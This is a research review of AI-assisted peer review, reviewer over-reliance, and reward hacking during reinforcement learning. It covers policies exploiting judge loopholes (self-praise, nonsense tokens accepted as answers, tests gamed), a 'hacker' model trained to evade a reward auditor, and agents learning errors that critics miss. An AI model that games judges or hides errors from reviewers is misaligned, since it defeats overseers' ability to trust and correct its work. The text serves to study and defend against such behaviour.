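Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms.

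Human reviewers may find far fewer planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper about an AI agent's research. Four of them had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an "audit agent" that could search the records and answer questions about them. They found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the first four. The improvement may have come from the audit agent, the extra records or both, although few people could search such records by hand in an hour.

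The reviewers did not simply copy the audit agent's claims. One disputed a numerical error the agent had reported by pointing to a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim. But only 14 of the group's 33 reported findings matched a planted error, and the other 19 could be real problems or false alarms. The experiment measured only which errors people reported, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected the paper.

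A reviewer can notice a serious problem and still approve the work. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers often flagged integrity problems in fabricated papers but still gave them passing scores.

### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help people reach correct verdicts. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a model to check single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chat model. The checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied, and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It made 50 attempts at each sentence and answered with the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

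The model judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online and working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Jain and colleagues looked for a form of help that would improve people's verdicts on these sentences, even though the model was less accurate on them than the majority vote.

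The experiment had ten groups of participants. One group worked without the model's help, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output. The table shows how often individuals gave the correct verdict with each of the main forms of help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
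| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Full arguments for two opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

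Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong judgement when the person would have done better alone. People over-relied on the model when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. The same output helped them most when the model was right, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. OpenAI saw a milder form of over-reliance with CriticGPT. People using it left more invented bugs in their critiques than people working alone did.

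Only the quotations with search results raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because people still had to decide what each quotation proved. The model may also have found useful quotations even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The opposing arguments did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help either, and people may have ignored them. They were twice as long as the next-longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

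Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation experiment with more people, letting majority votes decide the 280 sentences and the model decide the rest. This combination judged 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the model alone. Practice may explain part of the two-point gain from the quotations, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little.

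In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at fact-checking and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing people the full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A developer who gives reviewers an AI assistant would therefore need to keep checking whether it helps.

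A critic of research could follow the same approach by showing reviewers the line of code or log entry it flags and letting them decide whether there is a problem. This would be less safe if the critic had learned to persuade, because selective quotation can mislead. The policy that Wen and colleagues trained learned to pick out passages that seemed to support its wrong answers.

### Help with harder questions

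Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on a wider range of questions. Some required scientific knowledge or reading long documents, and others were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and a majority vote of people recruited online answered 49.9% correctly. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which left little room to improve on the model. The best method for choosing between the two was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

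Xu and colleagues took some of the questions the model was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

| | People without help | People who saw the top two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

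People with this help did about as well as the model, which was right on 37.7% of these questions. Most of their improvement came from adopting the model's correct answers. They tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and on tedious questions they sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but when the model was wrong, people were no less accurate with help than without it. A more precise description is that the help did little to correct the model's mistakes. Even that is uncertain, because 76 questions may be too few to detect a real gain of five points, and one effect being significant while the other is not doesn't show that the two effects differ. The participants working "without help" could also use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some of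 their answers may have come from an AI model. None of the participants were recruited as experts, and experts might have been better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

On the questions about suspicious behaviour, the model's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a developer could not have used it to choose which transcripts people should check. Yet people could still add to the model's judgements. In one set of transcripts, they noticed an assistant steering a researcher towards giving out an email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links disguised as educational resources.

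### Four people with the same critique

If several reviewers read the same critique, they may agree more without being more accurate. A small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk. ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that the ICLR conference had rejected in 2025. Four newly recruited people read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

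Only two of the four recruits looked at the paper itself. An editor who saw only the ratings might think four people had independently judged the paper borderline, when all of them had started from the same list of strengths and weaknesses. In terms of the shared-error model for human evaluators, giving reviewers the same critique can turn individual errors into shared ones, which averaging cannot remove.

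This illustration doesn't prove that the critique caused the agreement. The study covered one paper, the two groups consisted of different people, and the original ratings came after the paper's authors had replied to their reviewers. Four people could also give similar ratings by chance. The correct rating is unknown, so the closer ratings may have been better or worse than the original ones. All four recruits found the task easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved the quality of their work, but the fourth, one of the two who had looked at the paper, thought it lowered the quality.

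The study also shows that reviewers can reach different verdicts from the same critique. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT which rating best matched its own critique, it chose 8, two points above the highest rating from the people who had read that critique. A developer who trains an agent on such verdicts therefore also trains it on each reviewer's sense of how much a weakness matters.

Reviewers could preserve some independence by recording a verdict before they read the critique. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with this design. Fifty students will lock in a review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same amount of time. The equal time matters because a second look could improve a review even without AI help.

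### Randomised trials at two conferences

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The system commented on the reviews and did not look for new flaws in the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might already answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it.

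Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback lengthened the average review by 14 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, this sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so it does not represent the typical effect of the feedback.

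The feedback had little effect on verdicts. Slightly more reviewers changed at least one score before the authors replied (8.1%, compared with 7.5%), but the change in average score did not differ significantly. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, which was not a statistically significant difference either.

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the scores or decisions became more accurate. Doing so would have required knowing which papers deserved acceptance. The system also seldom flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it did so only when it could identify the error with certainty and quote the relevant passage. The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews more specific, but it is therefore weak evidence about critics that look for flaws in the work itself.

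In a trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Deng and colleagues assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that let them use a model to understand papers and polish their writing. Acceptance rates under the two policies differed by only half a percentage point, and average scores by 0.01. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the policy that allowed models.

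Widespread rule-breaking could have hidden a larger effect. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using a language model. The permissive policy still barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, but 36.5% of respondents under that policy reported this or some other forbidden use. Like the ICLR trial, this one did not measure accuracy.

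A direct test would need papers with known flaws. Researchers could plant serious errors in some papers, give an AI critic to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and record how often each group rejected the flawed papers and accepted the sound ones.

### How hit rates and false alarms change verdicts

The earlier example of an agent whose training has made its errors hard to spot can show what such a test might find. Of the agent's 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong. Its reviewers accept all 800 correct outputs and 70% of the wrong ones, so they make 140 mistakes.

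Now suppose the developer gives the reviewers a critic that raises a serious and correct objection to 70% of the wrong outputs, close to the share of errors that Litvak's best system caught. It also raises a serious but false objection to 20% of the right ones.

The 20% is an assumption, because studies usually count false criticisms, not the outputs that receive them. The two rates can differ a lot. If a critic made five criticisms of every paper and each had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, 56% of papers would receive at least one false criticism, though many of the false criticisms might be too minor to affect a verdict.

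Let f be the reviewers' false positive rate without the critic, h the critic's hit rate, b the chance that a reviewer believes a correct objection, and v the chance that a reviewer who believes an objection rejects the output. If reviewers otherwise decide as they would have done alone, their new false positive rate is

f(1 − hbv)

A higher hit rate achieves little if either b or v is small. Similarly, if the critic raises false objections to a fraction a of the correct outputs, and reviewers believe a fraction d of those objections, reviewers will reject a fraction a × d × v of the correct outputs.

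The table compares three kinds of reviewer. Careful reviewers believe 80% of correct objections and 10% of false ones, and they reject every output to which they believe an objection. Lenient reviewers believe objections at the same rates, but when they believe one they reject the output only a quarter of the time. Deferential reviewers believe every objection and reject every output that receives one.

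| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Critic, careful reviewers | 62 | 16 | 78 |
| Critic, lenient reviewers | 120 | 4 | 124 |
| Critic, deferential reviewers | 42 | 160 | 202 |

The same critic nearly halves the mistakes of careful reviewers but increases those of deferential reviewers by 44%. A developer who measured only the false positive rate would prefer the deferential reviewers, because they accept the fewest wrong outputs.

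If the developer trains the agent on these verdicts, the agent's incentive to be right depends on how much more reward a right output earns than a wrong one. Without a critic, the average difference is 0.30, since reviewers accept all of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones. The critic raises it to 0.67 with careful reviewers and 0.59 with deferential ones, so at first the agent has a stronger incentive to be right even with deferential reviewers.

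This advantage disappears if the agent learns to make only errors that the critic misses. Reviewers would then accept 70% of its wrong outputs, as they did without the critic, but false objections would still reduce its reward for right ones. The difference in reward would fall to 0.28 with careful reviewers and 0.10 with deferential ones. Deferential reviewers would therefore provide a much weaker incentive than reviewers with no critic.

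The calculation assumes that reviewers look just as hard at outputs the critic does not object to, but they may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people who rely on automated systems sometimes overlook problems that the system does not flag. It adds that the size of this effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. If the critic's silence led careful reviewers to accept 90% of the errors it missed, instead of 70%, a correct output would earn only 0.08 more than such an error. Developers should therefore test reviewers on flawed outputs that the critic has passed, as well as those it has criticised.

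## Changing the scrutiny over time

A reviewer who can spot an agent's errors today may miss most of them after a few hundred more training steps. Training on approval favours errors the reviewer overlooks, so the reviewer's false positive rate rises even though their skill hasn't changed.

A fixed reward model eventually scores outputs unlike those it learned from. A checker can also struggle simply because a stronger model produced the work. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

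Developers can change the scrutiny over time by collecting new ratings on the latest outputs, varying the criteria, auditing at random, or judging the work again later. How often they need to do this depends on how quickly a policy learns to exploit a flaw in the review.

### How soon a policy exploits a flaw

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this speed by planting flaws in a model judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, trains on the sum. Because the researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its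 answers. The table shows the training step at which this began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| A warm closing remark | Never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Never |

The starting points depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Other reasonable thresholds would move most starting points by fewer than 50 steps, but could put the start of the format bias as late as step 443. The two biases marked "never" might have emerged in a longer run.

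The policy began exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it. Larger bonuses also led to earlier exploitation. When the researchers raised the bonus for particular phrases in medical answers from 0.3 to 1.0, exploitation began at step 70 instead of step 133.

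Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. With the standard bonus, the favoured medical phrases rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. Even when told to use the format, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time.

A planted bias could badly hurt the policy's performance. The policy scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

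Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when it began. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Checking a run cost about five cents. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

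The researchers did not test the agent on the two runs without hacking, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The agent also read complete logs after training ended. To change the judge in time, a developer would need the agent to recognise a shortcut from a partial log, while the shortcut was still rare.

### Predicting the first flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with the correct answers, but some also accepted nonsense such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. With 256 outputs per training step, the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

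E = 256 × g × f

Here g is the share of the starting policy's outputs that use the trick, and f is the judge's false positive rate for it. Lyu and colleagues call E the trick's exposure.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced these tricks by itself, so they first taught it 14 of them by mixing examples into its fine-tuning data. They then did 33 training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. In all 12 runs where the policy came to exploit a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. A developer who had audited only the judge would have named the wrong flaw in half of those runs.

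All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. When few genuine attempts succeed, a rewarded trick scores higher than most other outputs, so the algorithm reinforces it more strongly. This suggests that research agents are at risk, because their tasks are often too hard for them.

Exploitation began after roughly 281/E steps, where E is the exposure. If 1% of outputs use a trick and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, the exposure is about 2 and exploitation should begin after about 140 steps. If 2% of outputs use it, exploitation should begin after about 70. To check the method, Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before six new runs, each with only two planted tricks. They named the right trick every time, but exploitation began about a third sooner than predicted.

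These results come from one small model and a list of known tricks. A developer cannot calculate the exposure of tricks that nobody has thought of, and a research agent may well find some.

### How often scrutiny must change

In both studies, a flaw could take hold within tens of steps. In CHERRL, replacing the judge every 50 steps would have put the first replacement before any of the six biases took hold, but replacing it every 100 steps would have been too late for two of them. Lyu and colleagues' predictions could be off by a factor of almost two in either direction, so a cautious developer would change the judge after about half the predicted time, or 140/E steps, where E is the trick's exposure. For an exposure of 4, that is every 35 steps.

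These step counts are specific to the experiments because they depend on the learning rate and the number of outputs per step. The number of times the judge rewards a trick may be a better guide. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation began after 234 to 804 such rewards. A human reviewer would take a long time to approve that many research papers, but a model judge could do it in an afternoon.

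Replacing the judge helps only if the new judge rejects the trick, and the policy may have other tricks it can use. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had previously succeeded. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because the policy switched to another trick.

Rotating between judges with different flaws could work better, and a rough calculation shows how much rotation it would take. Suppose one judge accepts a trick with probability f, all the others reject it, and the flawed judge handles a share s of the training steps. The trick then succeeds with probability sf. If ordinary outputs succeed with probability q, the trick stops being worthwhile when

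sf < q

Lyu and colleagues' vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of outputs on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. If a vulnerable judge accepts a trick 90% of the time, it can safely handle up to about 72% of the steps on easy problems but only 22% on hard ones. Five judges with different flaws might be barely enough on hard problems, since each would handle 20% of the steps. But rotation doesn't help if all five accept the same trick, and model judges share many errors.

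In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a policy with a flawed checker but regularly replaced it with a trusted one for a single step. When the flaw had only stalled the policy's progress, using the trusted checker every 10 steps was enough for learning to continue, though more slowly. When the flaw had made accuracy collapse, they had to use the trusted checker every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trick that fooled the flawed checker.

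### New ratings on the latest outputs

Developers can retrain a reward model on the policy's latest outputs instead of replacing it. In iterated RLHF, people rate these outputs, the developers train a new reward model on the ratings, and the policy trains against it until the next round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model learned from these comparisons, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps.

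The gold model's scores for the policy rose over the rounds, and the gap between them and the smaller model's scores shrank. For most versions of the method, the improvement slowed after the third round. Every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round.

The developers got much better results when they trained each new reward model on the ratings from every round than when they used only the latest ratings or a sample of fixed size. A likely reason is that a reward model trained only on recent outputs never learns to reject tricks that the policy has stopped using, so the policy can start using them again.

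Developers must also decide which policy to start each round from. Continuing from the latest policy saves work but keeps its flaws, and policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover. Restarting from the original model each time was more reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

The gold model both supplied the ratings and measured the result, so the experiment shows how well a reward model can track its raters, but not whether the raters were right. Iterated RLHF corrects the reward model's errors in predicting its raters' judgments, but leaves the raters' own mistakes in place.

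Developers can also collect examples of a known trick and train the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this training cut the average number of wrong outputs that a judge accepted during training from 655 to 42, and prevented all eight collapses caused by such errors. But when the researchers searched for new tricks, they found some that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

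### Varying the criteria

With rubric rewards, a developer can change what the judge looks for while keeping the same judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested the simplest way to do this. At every training step they removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair.

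They trained policies on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each policy on separate benchmarks with their own rubrics. Without dropout, the held-out scores of the eight-billion-parameter policy peaked after 200 to 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The table compares this policy's held-out scores with and without 50% dropout.

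| | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so it mainly helps a developer who has no held-out judge and is likely to train for too long. The results for smaller models were mixed, and each figure comes from a single run.

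Yang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that randomly dropping rubric criteria has a limited effect. If each criterion has a probability x of being dropped, the average difference between two responses' total points is (1 − x) times what it would be under the full rubric. The training algorithm cancels out this scaling, so a trick that is rewarded under the full rubric is still rewarded on average. Dropout only makes the reward noisier, especially for responses whose advantage comes from one heavily weighted criterion.

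Overlapping criteria weaken the effect further. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped them together. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's responses, lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, below the score with no intervention.

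Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Some developers therefore rewrite rubrics during training, and could, for instance, add a penalty for padding when answers start to get longer. Wang and colleagues list changing rubrics among the methods that may reduce reward hacking, though CHERRL did not test them. Developers who change the rubric should keep a fixed set of criteria for measurement, because otherwise a change in the score could come from either the policy or the rubric. They also need a way to detect missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate would not detect them, because it uses the same rubric as the training judge.

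### Auditing at random

Some checks are too expensive to apply to every output, such as rerunning an experiment or tracing every number in a paper. A developer can apply them to a random sample and penalize the agent heavily for what they find. Suppose an unsupported claim earns the agent a if it passes and costs it L if an audit catches it, while an honest report earns b. The developer audits a share p of the outputs, and an audit detects an unsupported claim with probability d. Honesty pays when

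b > (1 − pd)a − pdL

which is the same as pd > (a − b)/(a + L). Say the unsupported claim earns 1 and the honest report 0.6. The table shows the share of outputs that the developer would have to audit.

| Detection rate | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 30% | 67% | 13% |
| 10% | Impossible | 40% |
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the detection rate d is near zero, no audit rate helps. A larger penalty could in theory make up for a low detection rate, but this approach has limits in practice.

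CHERRL and the studies by Lyu and Yang all used a training algorithm that scores several outputs for the same prompt, then divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a score cannot fall more than about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so raising the penalty from 9 to 900 would change very little.

The other is false alarms. If audits also condemn a share e of honest reports, and each of these loses its reward and incurs the penalty, the condition becomes

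p[d(a + L) − e(b + L)] > a − b

Luo and colleagues used a model to check AI-written papers. When it had the code and logs, it caught 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. At those rates, with a penalty of 1 and the same payoffs as before, auditing 37% of papers would be enough. When the model had only the paper, it caught 47% and wrongly flagged 44%, and even auditing every paper would not be enough. Giving auditors the code and logs would therefore help more than having them audit more papers.

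The detection rate also differs between kinds of error. If audits catch most invented numbers but few misleading interpretations, training will discourage only the invented numbers. The developer therefore has to meet the condition for the errors that audits catch least often.

Auditing outputs at random keeps an agent from learning which ones won't be checked, but it can waste effort. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on models trained to agree with their own most common answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. A developer could audit the most suspicious outputs along with a random sample of the rest.

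Developers can also try to raise the detection rate by training an auditor against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a "hacker" model learned to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The auditor, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity, learned to tell the hacker's exploits from good responses. It was also trained on the hacker's older exploits so that it would still detect them.

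The researchers then trained a new policy, using the auditor on every output instead of a sample. They multiplied each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence that the response was genuine. That confidence averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. If both responses had a reward of 0.9 and the researchers squared the confidence, the genuine response's reward would fall to 0.71 and the exploit's to 0.04.

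The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter policy. For the middle column, the researchers used no auditor and retrained the reward model once on the hacker's outputs.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained once | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that gamed the visible tests | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that passed held-out tests | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| Sycophantic answers | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
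| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |

The auditor greatly reduced gaming, but the held-out pass rate rose only slightly. Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model to continuous checking, since a policy can eventually find a way around a one-time fix. But the auditor also stayed fixed while the final policy trained, so the policy could find a way around it too. The auditor's advantage may come instead from access to the reward model's internal activity, which distinguished exploits from good responses much better than the reward did.

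An auditor also needs training on the right kind of exploit. One trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognising needlessly long answers, but little better than chance at recognising programs that gamed their tests. Auditing research agents is harder still. Beigi and colleagues could confirm which responses were good using known answers or tests, and a research plan has neither.

### Judging again later

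Later reviewers can have information that no reviewer had at first. By then, other teams may have replicated a result or failed to, and a stronger model may find an error that earlier ones missed. An agent cannot have trained against a judge that did not yet exist, although it may have learned tricks that also work on the new judge. Developers have to keep an agent's code and logs as well as its papers so that later reviewers can judge the work.

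The main attempt to train a research agent on delayed verdicts uses citations. Tong and colleagues collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had received significantly more citations. They trained judges to pick the more-cited paper using only the titles and abstracts. On papers from 2025, published after those in the training data, the most accurate judge was right 83.1% of the time, up from 71.7% before training. A judge had to pick the right paper in both orders to be counted as correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

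They then used a smaller judge to train a policy that proposes follow-up ideas for existing papers. The policy wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three held-out models preferred the trained policy's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the judge with the same model before its citation training, the panel still preferred the trained policy's ideas 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations.

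Nobody carried out the ideas, and the panel was only guessing at their impact. The policy's reward came from a fixed model's predictions of delayed verdicts on its work, rather than from actual verdicts, and a policy can exploit that model like any other. To fix this, developers would have to carry out some of the ideas, wait for the results, and update the judge.

Citations may also measure popularity more than quality. The judge that did best on the 2025 papers was trained only on citations, yet it picked the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time and the one with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time. It may have learned to recognise good research, which tends to do well on all three measures, or merely fashionable topics and appealing abstracts. The training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher, and when they compared papers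 on similar topics, which makes it less likely that the judge was relying only on famous names or broad subject areas. But an abstract seldom reveals whether the results are true, so a fabricated paper with an attractive abstract could receive the same prediction as a sound one.

Delayed verdicts would be better if they came from replications and practical results, but these are much rarer and slower to arrive. Developers may have released several new models by the time they learn that an agent's claim was false. They can still use the verdict to train the next agent, but they cannot take back a decision that relied on the claim. Delayed verdicts are therefore least useful for irreversible decisions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment research, the first clear sign of a mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous system.
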